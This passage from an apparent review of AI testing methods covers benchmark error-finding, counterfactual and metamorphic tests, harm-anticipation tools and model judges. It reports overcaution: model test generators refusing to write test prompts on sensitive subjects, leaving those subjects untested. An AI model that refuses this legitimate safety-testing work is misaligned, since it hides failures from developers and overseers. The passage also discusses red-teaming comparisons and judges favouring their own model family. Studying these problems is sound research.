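Comparing coverage is easier when people and automated testers search the same material and record each problem they find. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to measure what AI systems can do. A faulty task can make a correct answer look like a failure. The paper's tool, BenchGuard, gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, marking script and technical set-up, and asks it to find errors and contradictions. A person then has to check the findings.

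Tu and colleagues first tested the tool on 50 bioinformatics tasks from the BIXBench benchmark. Experts had already reviewed these tasks and revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues and counted how many each of five models identified exactly.

| Model | Findings across 50 tasks | Experts' issues found, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 114 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 102 | 12 |
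| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 9 |
| All five together | 383 | 20 |

The number of findings a model reported was a poor measure of how many of the experts' issues it found. Gemini 3.0 Flash reported the most findings, but Opus 4.6 reported just over half as many and matched more of the experts' issues. The five models together found seven more issues than the best one alone, so a single automated tester can miss issues that another would find. All five cost less than $15 to run and took under 12 minutes.

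The models came close to finding three of the remaining four issues, but none found the last, an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio". Most of the near misses involved conventions of the field. Such issues are hard to find by comparing documents, because the instructions and the marking script may be consistent and still be unclear to a biologist.

All five models caught a mismatch between instructions and solution that the experts missed. One reference solution removed two samples from the data, although the instructions asked for all the significant genes. Tu and colleagues suggest that whoever wrote the solution knew a good scientific reason to remove them, so the step seemed too obvious to mention. The models had only the written material, which didn't explain the removal. After checking the models' findings that matched none of the experts' issues, Tu and colleagues identified five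 groups of strong possible errors. If all five are genuine, the experts and the models together found 29 problems, 20 of which both found.

BenchGuard also found 12 errors in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, and the benchmark's authors confirmed them. Reviewers, including nine subject experts, had missed these errors in several rounds of review. In one task, the instructions named the wrong data file. In another, the instructions required drugs to be written in a chemical notation, but the marking script looked for their ordinary names.

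This is the best evidence here that people and models miss different things, but the setting favoured the models. They had all the relevant documents, and many errors were contradictions between two documents. A tester examining a chatbot has no reference solution to compare it with, and may need to know who will use it to recognise a failure. The models were also stricter or more cautious than the experts, which produced many extra findings, including warnings about minor wording issues.

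### Where a model tester refuses to write the test

A language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write tests about them. In the Seed2Harvest study, this happened with some particularly sensitive prompts. The method should have produced 28,000 new prompts, 28 from each seed, but 350 (1.25%) were missing. Because refusals depend on the subject, they could be concentrated on a few seeds, and 350 prompts would be all the variations of 12 or 13 seeds. The most sensitive subjects might then have no new tests, even though the total number of tests would hardly change.

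Refusals had a greater effect when the models received strategies but no human examples. All four models refused so often that Quaye and colleagues settled for 150 prompts per strategy. The human examples may therefore have helped by reducing refusals, a benefit that the diversity scores don't measure. They gave the models a harmless-sounding sentence to vary, whereas a request to invent a prompt for a harmful picture makes the purpose plainer.

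A generator's refusal to write tests can also make the system under test look safer than it is, because a subject without tests has no reported failures. A testing tool should record the refused requests and pass those subjects to a person or another model. If a person takes them on, that person has to write the most disturbing material, a burden that automation was supposed to reduce.

Large developers can partly avoid this problem. In some experiments, Wallace and colleagues used an internal "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, as the attacker. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red internal to keep its abilities from malicious users. Independent testers who use commercial models don't have this option, so their automated tests may be weakest where outside scrutiny matters most. However, there is little evidence on how often models refuse. Quaye and colleagues did not set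 out to measure refusals, and their four models date from 2024 and 2025.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would give people and the automated tester the same version of the system under test, the same information about it, the same feedback after each attempt and the same rules. In Gray Swan's competition, for example, attackers usually had to hide the attack from the user, and an attacker allowed to ignore that rule would have an easier task.

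Human and automated testers can't have equal budgets in every sense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, notes that automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people. They may still take less time, so this doesn't make them worse. Limiting both to 100 attempts would waste the machine's speed, while giving both a week would let the machine make far more attempts. Researchers could instead limit money and time, and report how many kinds of failure each had found as the budget was used. They would also need to decide how to count the cost of training an automated attacker, which is large for the first test but small per test if the developer uses the attacker hundreds of times.

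Which people the software is compared with matters as much as the budget. *The Attacker Moves Second* warns that an average over everyone in an open competition can make people look weaker than they are, because it includes beginners and participants who submit the same thing repeatedly. A company should compare the software with the testers it currently relies on, whether they are specialists or volunteers. Random assignment would be better still for a study like Crucible, because users' skill and the difficulty of the challenge would no longer influence whether they used automation.

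To measure coverage, researchers would also have to let both human and automated testers decide what to look for. They could describe the product and its users and ask for any failure that matters, without listing the harmful actions in advance. Reviewers who don't know who found each failure could then group the results, once by the harm done and once by the likely cause.

The report would give how many kinds of failure only people found, how many only the automated tester found, and how many both found. In the shopping assistant example, with B as the person and A as the software, these numbers are seven, one and one. Such a small overlap would also suggest that many kinds remain undiscovered, because two thorough searches of a short list would find mostly the same items.

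Gray Swan's recurring competition could host part of this experiment if automated attackers entered under the same rules as everyone else. Its organisers would also have to offer a prize for failures that none of their scenarios describe.

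## Whether model-written hypotheses and counterfactuals are valid tests

Comparing how many failures people and software find makes sense only if the failures are real. A system can fail a test because the test itself is faulty. This is a particular danger when a model writes the tests, because it can repeat the same mistake in thousands of test cases before anyone reads one.

Counterfactual pairs are easy to get wrong because they are supposed to isolate a single cause. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They call a classifier counterfactually fair if, for every text *x* and every counterfactual *x′* made from it,

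|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ *ε*,

where *f* is the classifier's score and *ε* is the largest difference the tester will tolerate. A classifier can break this rule because it is unfair or because *x′* is a bad counterfactual for *x*.

### What makes a pair valid

A counterfactual pair is a valid test if the two sentences differ only in the chosen feature, both sound natural, and the tester knows whether the correct output should stay the same or change.

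Changing one feature often means changing several words. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". Swapping only the group's name would produce "Jews go to church", which is a much stranger claim. A language model can change all the words that belong together, but it may also change too many. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues asked Google's LaMDA model to rewrite internet comments so that they were no longer about Muslims. One commenter had argued that headscarves are a cultural choice, since some Muslim women don't wear them. LaMDA replaced the headscarves with yarmulkes and the Muslim women with Jewish men. The result reads well, but the gender changed along with the religion, so a tester could not tell which caused a difference in scores.

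An edit can also change too little. Replacing "transgender athletes" with "cisgender athletes" removes the word "transgender" but keeps the subject, because people seldom write "cisgender athletes" unless they are discussing transgender issues.

Unnatural sentences cause a different problem, because the system may react to the broken wording. Fryer and colleagues deleted every keyword about Islam from a comment complaining that an article had never mentioned "islam", "islamic" or "Muslim". This left a complaint that the article had never mentioned "", "" or "". A classifier's score for that sentence is weak evidence of how it treats Muslims.

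Even a clean, natural edit fails as a test if it changes the correct output in a way the tester didn't expect. For example, "Muslims fast during Ramadan" is true, but "Christians fast during Ramadan" is generally false. A test that expects the same output for both sentences is therefore valid for a toxicity classifier, which should find both harmless, but invalid for a fact-checking system, which should give different answers.

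Garg and colleagues use the term *asymmetric counterfactuals* for pairs that should get different outputs. Their example is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People often use the first as an insult but rarely the second, so a toxicity classifier should score them differently. A developer who forced the scores to match might let the insult through, which would harm the group that the test was meant to protect.

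To avoid most such pairs, Garg and colleagues concentrated on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic. A harmless comment usually stays harmless when one group is swapped for another, but an abusive comment may be abusive only because it repeats a stereotype about one group. This restriction makes the pairs more reliable, but testers learn little from them about how the classifier handles abuse.

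### Metamorphic testing and its false alarms

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write each metamorphic test, of which the counterfactual pair is the simplest form, as an implication:

*R*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) ⇒ *R*<sub>o</sub>(*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), *f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>)).

If the inputs have the relation *R*<sub>i</sub>, the outputs should have the relation *R*<sub>o</sub>. For example, if a program squares numbers and *x*<sub>2</sub> = −*x*<sub>1</sub>, the two outputs should be equal, so a tester can find errors without knowing the square of any number. With a language model, *x*<sub>2</sub> might be a paraphrase of *x*<sub>1</sub>, and the answers should also agree. In one test, GPT-4 was asked whether a description of a man playing implied that he was performing. It answered "neutral"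 to the original wording and "entailment" to a paraphrase, so at least one answer was wrong.

Software can compute −*x* exactly but can only attempt a paraphrase. Faulty changes to the input text were the most common source of false alarms in the 560,000 tests that Cho and colleagues ran. For example, a rule that should have added a spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. A model's failure to answer the altered question is little evidence of a weakness.

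Comparing the outputs caused further false alarms. The software often failed to recognise two answers as equivalent when both meant that the information was unknown. This caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. Some questions also had more than one right answer. For example, a model could correctly answer "son" or "successor" when asked how Charles I and Charles II were related.

Cho and colleagues checked by hand up to three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, and found that 38% were false alarms. Their sample gave relations with thousands of violations no more weight than relations with a few, so the 38% is not an estimate for all of the roughly 99,000 violations. Earlier studies of metamorphic testing in language systems reported false-alarm rates from 0% to 57%, depending on the task and the relation.

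Rerunning the tests doesn't reliably separate genuine failures from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran every test that had produced a violation nine more times. Among the violations they had read, 21% of the genuine failures recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty inputs. Keeping only the violations that recurred every time would therefore discard most of the genuine failures and keep nearly half of these false alarms.

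Metamorphic tests also miss many errors, because a model can be consistently wrong. Cho and colleagues could count these cases because the datasets included correct answers. In about 27% of the tests, the model's answer to the original input was wrong but the relation still held. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the test flagged a violation, so the tests flagged only about a quarter of the cases in which the original answer was wrong. A further 11% of the tests flagged a violation although the original answer was right, often because the model answered the changed input incorrectly. Testing only the labelled originals would have missed those errors.

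### Who writes better counterfactuals

The first systems for writing counterfactuals depended on people to check the results. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences to edit a sentence in a requested way, such as adding a negation or replacing one word. In earlier research, people took four to five minutes to write a counterfactual by hand and tended to overlook whole types of edit. Given "It is great for kids", a person might think of "not great" but miss "great for no one".

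In the Polyjuice study, people only labelled model-written sentences, which took about 70% less effort than writing them. Raters considered 76% to 86% of the sentences fluent, depending on the task. Between 40% and 63% of the edits left the correct label unchanged, so Wu and colleagues removed these when they needed pairs with different labels. The best available models lost 9 to 19 points of accuracy on the remaining edited sentences. The average loss on sets written by experts was about 10 points, so the model-written tests seem to have been at least as demanding.

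Without a person to filter its output, Polyjuice did badly. Fryer and colleagues compared it with three other ways of removing references to Islam from 200 harmless comments. One method deleted keywords, another replaced them with Christian equivalents, and the third used LaMDA. Three of the researchers rated the results without knowing which method produced each one. A rewritten comment passed if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, should have the same toxicity label as the original, and kept roughly the same meaning.

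| Method | Fluent | Reference removed | Same correct label | Passed all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting keywords | 46.6% | 87.6% | 99.5% | 33.0% |
| Replacing keywords | 96.5% | 88.7% | 100% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 71.2% | 15.4% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 96.3% | 62.3% |

The word list did better than the language model, but the topic probably helped, since many Islamic terms have an obvious Christian counterpart. For comments about Judaism, sexual orientation and transgender people, the two methods performed almost equally, with 35% to 51% passing. The word list also produced less varied tests, because it always replaced one religion with another. Such a swap won't reveal that a classifier is more likely to flag comments that mention any religion.

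Many of LaMDA's failures came from the software that chose among its comments. LaMDA wrote up to 16 versions of each comment, and automatic measures picked one. In 105 of 200 cases where the chosen version failed, a researcher found a plausible version further down the list. Including those would have raised LaMDA's overall success rate to 75%, so a person may be more useful choosing from the list than approving the software's choice.

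Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared people and models directly, but on a different task. The goal was to change a sentence's correct label with a small edit, for example by making a sexist sentence harmless, and to train classifiers on the results. They took edits that people had written for earlier projects and had Polyjuice, ChatGPT and Google's open model Flan-T5 edit the same sentences. Two of the researchers then labelled 600 of the models' edits without looking at the originals.

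The models often failed to change the label, in 57% of their edits for sexism and 70% for hate speech. Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into a claim that men are less willing, which is still a sexist generalisation. ChatGPT did much better than the other two, failing 14% of the time for sexism and 42% for hate speech, but it rewrote far more of each sentence. For example, it turned "I do not like female engineering teachers" into "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers". In the sexism data, ChatGPT's edits changed nearly five times as many word pieces as people's edits did. With so many changes, a tester can't tell which one affected a classifier's output.

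Classifiers trained on human edits performed best on unfamiliar hate speech, closely followed by those trained on ChatGPT's edits. For sexism, a mixture of human and automated edits worked best. The comparison somewhat favoured the human edits, because the earlier projects had already removed invalid ones, while nobody had checked the labels of the models' edits before training.

Current models probably write more fluent and better-targeted counterfactuals than ChatGPT did in 2023, but recent research often measures quality with automatic scores that don't show whether a pair is a valid test. *iFlip* (2026), for instance, counts a counterfactual as valid if it changes the prediction of the model under study. This makes sense for explaining why the model made a prediction, but it can mislead a tester. When Azure's classifier labelled a man born into a wealthy family positive and one born into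 a poor family negative, the changed prediction was the fault, yet this kind of score would record the edit as a successful change of label. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also measures how often the prediction flips, along with how much of the original text survives. It cautions that a high closeness score doesn't prove that no smaller edit was possible.

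Using a separate model to judge whether the label has changed helps only partly. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compared such judges with people on a small sample of 45 counterfactuals. Even the best judge's rate of label changes differed from the people's by 22.78% on average, and the paper concludes that a fully automated process is insufficient. One judge overestimated the rate on one dataset and underestimated it on another, so a tester can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

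Another approach is to accept some bad edits and measure their effect. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tested models that review research papers. Language models edited the papers, either damaging the reasoning or rewording the text without changing its meaning. People checked whether each of 92 edits from ten papers affected the paper's soundness, was plausible and was small. The researchers considered the edits good enough to use but expected some errors, so they compared the effects of damaging and harmless edits across a large set. If a reviewer's score drops just as much after harmless rewording, the drop doesn't show that the reviewer detected the faulty reasoning.

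### Why a hypothesis needs tests that could refute it

Even valid tests can mislead if the tester chooses only those likely to support a hypothesis. Rastogi and colleagues saw this among practitioners using AdaTest++, the tool that lets a tester direct a model's suggestions. One tester suspected that a sentiment classifier was biased against Mormons and asked for sentences that showed bias against them. But negative is the correct label for a hostile sentence, so a fair classifier would give it too. Rastogi and colleagues point out that the tester should also have looked at unbiased sentences about Mormons.

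How strongly a test result supports a hypothesis depends on how much more likely the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a biased classifier and a fair one would each label 95% of hostile sentences about Mormons negative. A negative label on these sentences is equally likely either way, so even a thousand of them would provide no evidence of bias. Suppose the biased classifier would also label 60% of neutral sentences negative, such as "My neighbour is a Mormon", while the fair one would label only 5% negative. A negative label on a neutral sentence is then 12 times as likely if the classifier is biased. A neutral label is less than half as likely (40% against 95%), so it counts against the hypothesis.

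The tester also needs to try the same sentence with another group. If "My neighbour is a Methodist" gets a negative label as well, the classifier may be reacting to religion in general.

Two other testers thought a question-answering bot couldn't do simple arithmetic, but they didn't save the questions it answered correctly, so nobody can calculate how often it fails. Eight saved failures could come from 10 questions, a failure rate of 80%, or from 200, a rate of 4%. One of the two also made a sum longer by adding terms such as "+ 5" until the bot got it wrong. This could show how long a sum the bot can handle, but a search that continues until it finds a failure can't refute the claim that the bot is bad at arithmetic.

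The same tester handled another hypothesis better. The tester suspected that the bot invented proofs, and asked for one set of prompts requesting proofs of statements known to be true and another set for statements known to be false. The bot could have answered one set well and the other badly, so the results could show whether it invented evidence for everything or only for false claims.

A hypothesis written by a model needs the same treatment. Almost any failure seems to confirm "The classifier struggles with sensitive topics." "The classifier labels neutral sentences negative more often when they mention Mormons than when they mention Methodists" is more useful because a tester could disprove it. The tester can ask the model for a rival explanation and for sentences on which the two explanations predict different labels. These sentences should be new, since the failures that suggested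 the hypothesis will fit it whether or not it is true. Rastogi and colleagues want future tools to help people test such counter-hypotheses and decide when they have enough evidence to move on.

### How a few bad pairs can look like bias

Suppose a model writes 100 pairs of sentences to test whether a classifier treats a group unfairly. In each pair, the *target* sentence mentions the group and the *control* sentence doesn't. Only the target fails in 20 pairs, only the control fails in 5, and both pass or both fail in the other 75.

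McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for paired results, uses only the 25 pairs with different results. If mentioning the group made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to fail on either side. With *b* failures only in the target version and *c* only in the control, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (20 − 5)² / 25 = 9.0.

If there were no real difference, a result at least this large would occur about 0.3% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.003). Most researchers would call this strong evidence that the classifier treats the group differently.

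Suppose someone reads the 20 pairs and finds that 12 are invalid, perhaps because the model added a complaint whenever it mentioned the group. That leaves 8 failures against 5. The statistic falls to (8 − 5)² / 13 = 0.69, with *p* ≈ 0.41, so chance could easily explain the difference.

Only 12 of the 100 pairs had to be invalid for 60% of the apparent bias failures to be false. Invalid pairs can build up among the failures because bad edits often make a system fail. A high share of valid pairs overall, here up to 88%, is therefore little reassurance about the pairs that fail. Generating more pairs won't help if the model keeps making the same mistake, because a larger sample will only make the false result look more certain.

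The reader should also check the 5 pairs that failed only in the control version. If 3 of those are invalid too, the count becomes 8 against 2, the statistic is 3.6 and *p* is about 0.06, which is much stronger evidence of bias than 8 against 5. Someone who checks only the failures that count against the classifier will make it look fairer than it is. Ideally the reader would judge all 25 pairs without knowing which version failed, so that a wish to confirm or dismiss the bias couldn't influence the decision.

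### Which checks a model can do

Software can reliably list the words that changed, measure the size of an edit, search for keywords that should have disappeared and calculate McNemar's statistic. A language model can also screen for awkward sentences and for unintended changes in meaning, though less reliably. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) applies such screening to reviews that discuss several things at once. If the goal is to make the opinion of the food negative, one check tests whether that opinion has changed, and another tests whether the opinion of the service has stayed the same. A separate evaluator then looks for contradictions that these checks missed, such as a review that describes the same thing as "poor and smooth".

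These checks work best for removing obviously bad pairs before a person sees them. They are weaker at detecting indirect references. In the study by Fryer and colleagues, a small classifier screened LaMDA's rewrites for remaining references to Islam, but people still found references in more than a quarter of the rewrites that passed.

A person has to decide whether the correct output should stay the same across a counterfactual pair, because this depends on what the system is for and what the words mean to the people who use them. A model can suggest that "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" deserve different scores, but someone responsible for the product has to accept that standard. People also have to read the pairs a finding depends on and decide whether any other difference between the two inputs could explain the result.

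The choice of reader also matters. The three people who rated the rewritten comments for Fryer and colleagues were all white citizens of Western countries, and Fryer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced which substitutions the raters considered neutral. A Muslim reader might have noticed that a headscarf and a yarmulke attract different kinds of hostility, and rejected a pair that the others accepted.

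## Whether a model can decide what counts as harm

A reader who rejects swapping a headscarf for a yarmulke is judging what could hurt someone. Many testing tools now ask a language model to make such judgements. How far people can rely on its answers depends on whether the model has to foresee a harm, recognise one, or decide whether something counts as a harm.

Suppose a company plans a chatbot that helps pupils with maths. Before building it, the company needs someone to foresee harms, such as extra work for teachers who have to correct what the chatbot taught. Once pupils use it, someone has to recognise harms the company has already defined, for instance by picking out replies with wrong solutions. Someone also has to settle disputed cases, such as whether the company should count it as a harm if pupils without the chatbot feel left behind.

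Failing to foresee a harm leaves a gap in the list of things to test, and failing to recognize one in an output makes the count wrong. A wrong decision about what counts as harm affects the verdict on every output, even though the resulting count looks normal.

### Foreseeing harms that nobody has reported

In August 2020, students in the UK protested after the government used an algorithm to predict their grades for A-level exams cancelled because of Covid-19. About 40% received lower grades than expected, and poorer students suffered most. The government withdrew the grades, but by then families were appealing and universities faced unexpected numbers of students. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to show how many groups a single system can affect. The paper notes that engineers and project managers usually have to anticipate such effects, with little time and no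 training for it.

The tool AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI) works in small steps. The user describes a planned system and lists ways it could go wrong, such as rejecting a qualified job applicant. GPT-3 suggests who might be affected, such as the applicant or the applicant's family. AHA! then makes a grid with a row for each group and a column for each fault, and turns every cell into a short story that ends with the unfinished sentence "you may be harmed because". Crowd workers and GPT-3 each complete the sentence.

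Buçinca and colleagues tried this on five planned systems and collected 4,113 completions. They judged only 7% meaningless, and people had written nearly two-thirds of those, even though the researchers had already rejected about 40% of the crowd's responses as spam or careless work. Even a model as old as GPT-3 could therefore produce plausible examples of harm in large numbers.

The researchers sorted the examples into more than 50 kinds of harm. The table gives the average number of kinds of harm for each affected group. The last column is calculated from the unrounded values in the other three.

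| Planned system | Crowd | GPT-3 | Crowd and GPT-3 together | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of staff messages | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 | 8.6 |
| Content moderation | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 | 8.4 |
| Disease diagnosis | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 | 4.9 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| Loan applications | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 5.6 |

In four of the five cases, fewer than half of the kinds of harm appeared in both the crowd's list and GPT-3's. Some of the gain from combining the lists comes from volume, since each story had three completions from each source, and three more from either would also have added something. But the crowd wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and stereotypes, while GPT-3 wrote more about poor service, lost opportunities and well-being. The crowd was also a weak substitute for the people a system might hurt, since only 15% of those who answered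 a question about it thought that an AI system had ever harmed them.

AHA! still needed people to supply the context. In early trials, both crowd workers and GPT-3 described ways to misuse a system instead of the damage it might do, until the story explained how the prediction would be used. For the tool that monitors staff messages, the researchers had to add that it would notify the employee's manager.

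Nine specialists in responsible AI then reviewed the results and found harms and affected groups they believed they would have missed. They disagreed about whether developers should see AHA!'s list at the start or only after making their own. Some also warned that the tool replaces the work of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them.

In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested whether suggestions of this kind make people better at foreseeing harms on their own. The tool works inside the program where a developer writes instructions for a language model. It looks up news reports about similar AI incidents and has a model suggest uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit in a tree diagram. A smaller version, Farsight Lite, leaves out the tree.

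The study had 42 participants, all at Google. Each first listed harms of an email summariser unaided. They then thought about a classifier for toxic text, 14 of them using Farsight, 14 using Farsight Lite and 14 using a written guide. Finally, they all listed harms of an article summariser, again unaided. Compared with their first list, the Farsight group named 2.42 more harms on average and the Farsight Lite group named 3.00 more. The written guide group named 0.14 fewer, possibly because three of them were tired after reading the guide.

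Participants also changed how they looked for harms. Most had started by considering technical faults, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them began with who would use the product and for what. One realised that an "American-centric" outlook had kept them from imagining a government using such software to monitor phones.

Participants wrote the second list minutes after the first, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts. It is also unclear whether the extra harms were worth listing. Seven researchers, four of whom wrote the paper, rated how likely and how severe each harm was, without knowing which aid the participant had used. The average ratings did not change significantly after any of the aids, but the raters hardly agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With ratings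 this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real improvement or decline.

Some of the suggestions were far-fetched. For a maths tutor, Farsight suggested that scammers might use it to explain investment schemes to their victims. Participants disagreed about whether such suggestions were useful, and one said that even wrong ones helped them think of other users. A far-fetched idea does little damage when the user can delete it. A long list can still be a burden, though, and a few participants came away anxious about harms they could not prevent.

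Newer tools get their ideas from different sources. *RiskLens* (2026) describes BLIP, which collects undesirable effects of technology from online articles, and ExploreGen, which has a model generate possible uses of a technology and assign each to a risk category from the EU's AI Act. BLIP can find only effects that somebody has written about. A model's suggestions are similarly limited by its training data, but that limit is harder to see. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) therefore calls for systematic checks of which kinds of harm each model can and can't suggest.

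The case for using models is still strongest for foresight, because people can consider a suggestion without trusting it, and AHA!'s results show that a model adds ideas that a crowd lacks. The main risk is that people stop looking for more harms once they have a long list.

### Recognising a harm that someone has defined

Once the company has decided that a wrong solution counts as a failure, a model judge can apply that rule to thousands of replies. It costs far less than a team of people and can judge every new version of the chatbot by the same written instructions.

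Models have also agreed well with people on tasks with a clear standard. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to evaluate generated text, describes early studies in which models matched crowd workers on several labelling tasks. In one study, the models' ratings of short stories were consistent with those of experts. In the 2025 study of Bloom, the best judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86.

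A judge whose scores correlate highly with people's puts transcripts in nearly the same order as they do, but it may still disagree with them about which ones count as harmful. A judge that scored every conversation two points higher than people did would correlate perfectly with them, yet with Bloom's cut-off of 7 out of 10 it would also count every conversation that people had scored 5 or 6. For a question such as "Is this reply harmful?", the more useful figures are the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of harmless outputs that it clears.

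Judges can do badly on these measures even when the rules are clear. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that produces automatic checks. A person chooses the criteria and grades a sample of outputs. GPT-4 writes several checks for each criterion, either as short programs or as instructions for a model judge, and EvalGen keeps those that best match the person's grades. For a set of product descriptions, the chosen checks caught 73% of the bad ones but also failed 39% of the good ones. For a medical task, they caught 33% of the bad outputs and failed 10% of the good ones.

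SPADE, an earlier tool that picks its own criteria, used more than twice as many checks. It wrongly failed the same share of good product descriptions but caught only 49% of the bad ones. Some of its checks tested things nobody had asked for. Current models probably write better checks than GPT-4 did, but that would not have helped where the criterion itself was wrong.

Model judges are also not always consistent. Shankar and colleagues cite research in which judges reacted to harmless formatting changes, or chose a different answer when the same answers appeared in another order. A judge's instructions are a prompt, so two sensible wordings of the same rule can produce different verdicts. Gao and colleagues report that asking a judge to explain its ratings brought them closer to people's, but someone then has to check the explanations.

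Judges may also favour outputs from their own model family. Bloom's developers found that this bias differed between Claude models. Such self-preference matters most when a judge compares rival products. Suppose a judge from family A fails 5% of A's outputs and 9% of B's, while a judge from family B fails 9% of A's and 5% of B's. The two products may be equally good, with each judge favouring its own family. If both judges fail more of B's outputs, B is probably worse, though a bias shared by both judges could produce the same result. People would have to label some of the disputed outputs to find out.

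A judge from the same family as the product may share its gaps in knowledge as well as favour its familiar style, as with HAAC's Detector and the shopping assistant it checked. Shankar and colleagues recall a preprint by MIT researchers which claimed that GPT-4 could ace the university's exams in electrical engineering and computer science. Critics debunked it within hours, partly because it had relied on GPT-4 to grade its own answers. Using judges from several companies reduces the risk, but those models may have learned the same mistake from the same websites.

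Missing context causes errors that a better model alone can't fix. A reply that lists the highest safe dose of a painkiller is useful to a nurse but could be dangerous for someone in a crisis, and the transcript may not show which of them is asking. A human judge who sees only the transcript has the same difficulty. Companies can reduce the problem by telling the judge who uses the product and for what, which weakens this objection to model judges. However, someone still has to know which facts to include in the instructions.

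### When harmful outputs are rare

Even an accurate judge raises mostly false alarms if harm is rare enough. Suppose a company checks 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are harmful. Its judge flags 90% of the harmful outputs and clears 95% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 harmful outputs and 495 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
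| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. The judge wrongly flags just 5% of the harmless outputs, but there are 99 times as many of them as harmful ones. Anyone who treated every flag as correct would report that 5.85% of outputs are harmful, nearly six times the true rate. The judge also missed ten harmful outputs, which are among the 9,415 it cleared.

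The same judge would seem much better in a red-teaming exercise. If attackers made 10% of the outputs harmful, it would raise 1,350 flags, and 900 of them (67%) would be correct. A company that tests its judge on successful attacks and then uses it on ordinary conversations should therefore expect a far higher share of false alarms. A judge that cleared 99% of harmless outputs would do better, but still only 48% of its flags would be correct at the original rate of harm.

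Human labels can correct the estimated rate without anyone reading all 10,000 outputs. Let *r* be the true rate of harm, *f* the share of outputs that the judge flags, *s* its sensitivity and *c* its specificity. The flags consist of the harmful outputs that the judge catches and the harmless ones that it wrongly flags, so

*f* = *s* · *r* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*).

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

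People label a sample of outputs to estimate *s* and *c*. In the example, the formula gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%, the true rate. The company can then use the same *s* and *c* to correct the flag rate for the next 10,000 outputs, as long as the judge makes the same kinds of error on them. A new version of the product with subtler failures would break that assumption.

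When harm is rare, small errors in the labels have large effects. If the sample gave a specificity of 96% instead of 95%, the estimated rate of harm would more than double, to 2.2%. At 94%, the estimated rate would be negative. Sensitivity is also hard to estimate, because people have to find harms that the judge missed, and a random sample of 1,000 cleared outputs would contain about one such harm. If the labellers happened to find none, the estimated sensitivity would be 100%, and if they found three, it would be about 76%.

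A larger sample solves that problem, but more labels from the same people can't correct for a harm they don't see. Suppose another 100 of the 10,000 outputs contain a slang insult that only the people it targets would recognise. The labellers mark these outputs as harmless, and the judge flags five of them, the same share as for harmless outputs. The true rate of harm is now 2%, but the judge still raises 585 flags, its sensitivity and specificity, measured against the labels, are still 90% and 95%, and the formula still gives 1%.

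Labellers who knew the insult would count 200 harmful outputs. The judge would have flagged 95 of them, so its sensitivity would be 47.5%. It would also have flagged 490 of the 9,800 harmless outputs, so its specificity would be 95%. The formula would give 0.0085 / 0.425, or 2%. The correction works as well as before, as long as the company's labellers can recognise the harm.

### Settling whether something is a harm at all

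In the slang example, the company could find the right answer by asking the right people, but in other cases well-informed people disagree. One participant in the Farsight study wrote that a wrong summary of an article might damage journalists' reputations. On a scale from 1 to 4, three researchers rated the likelihood of this harm 1, 4 and 3, and its severity 1, 3 and 4.

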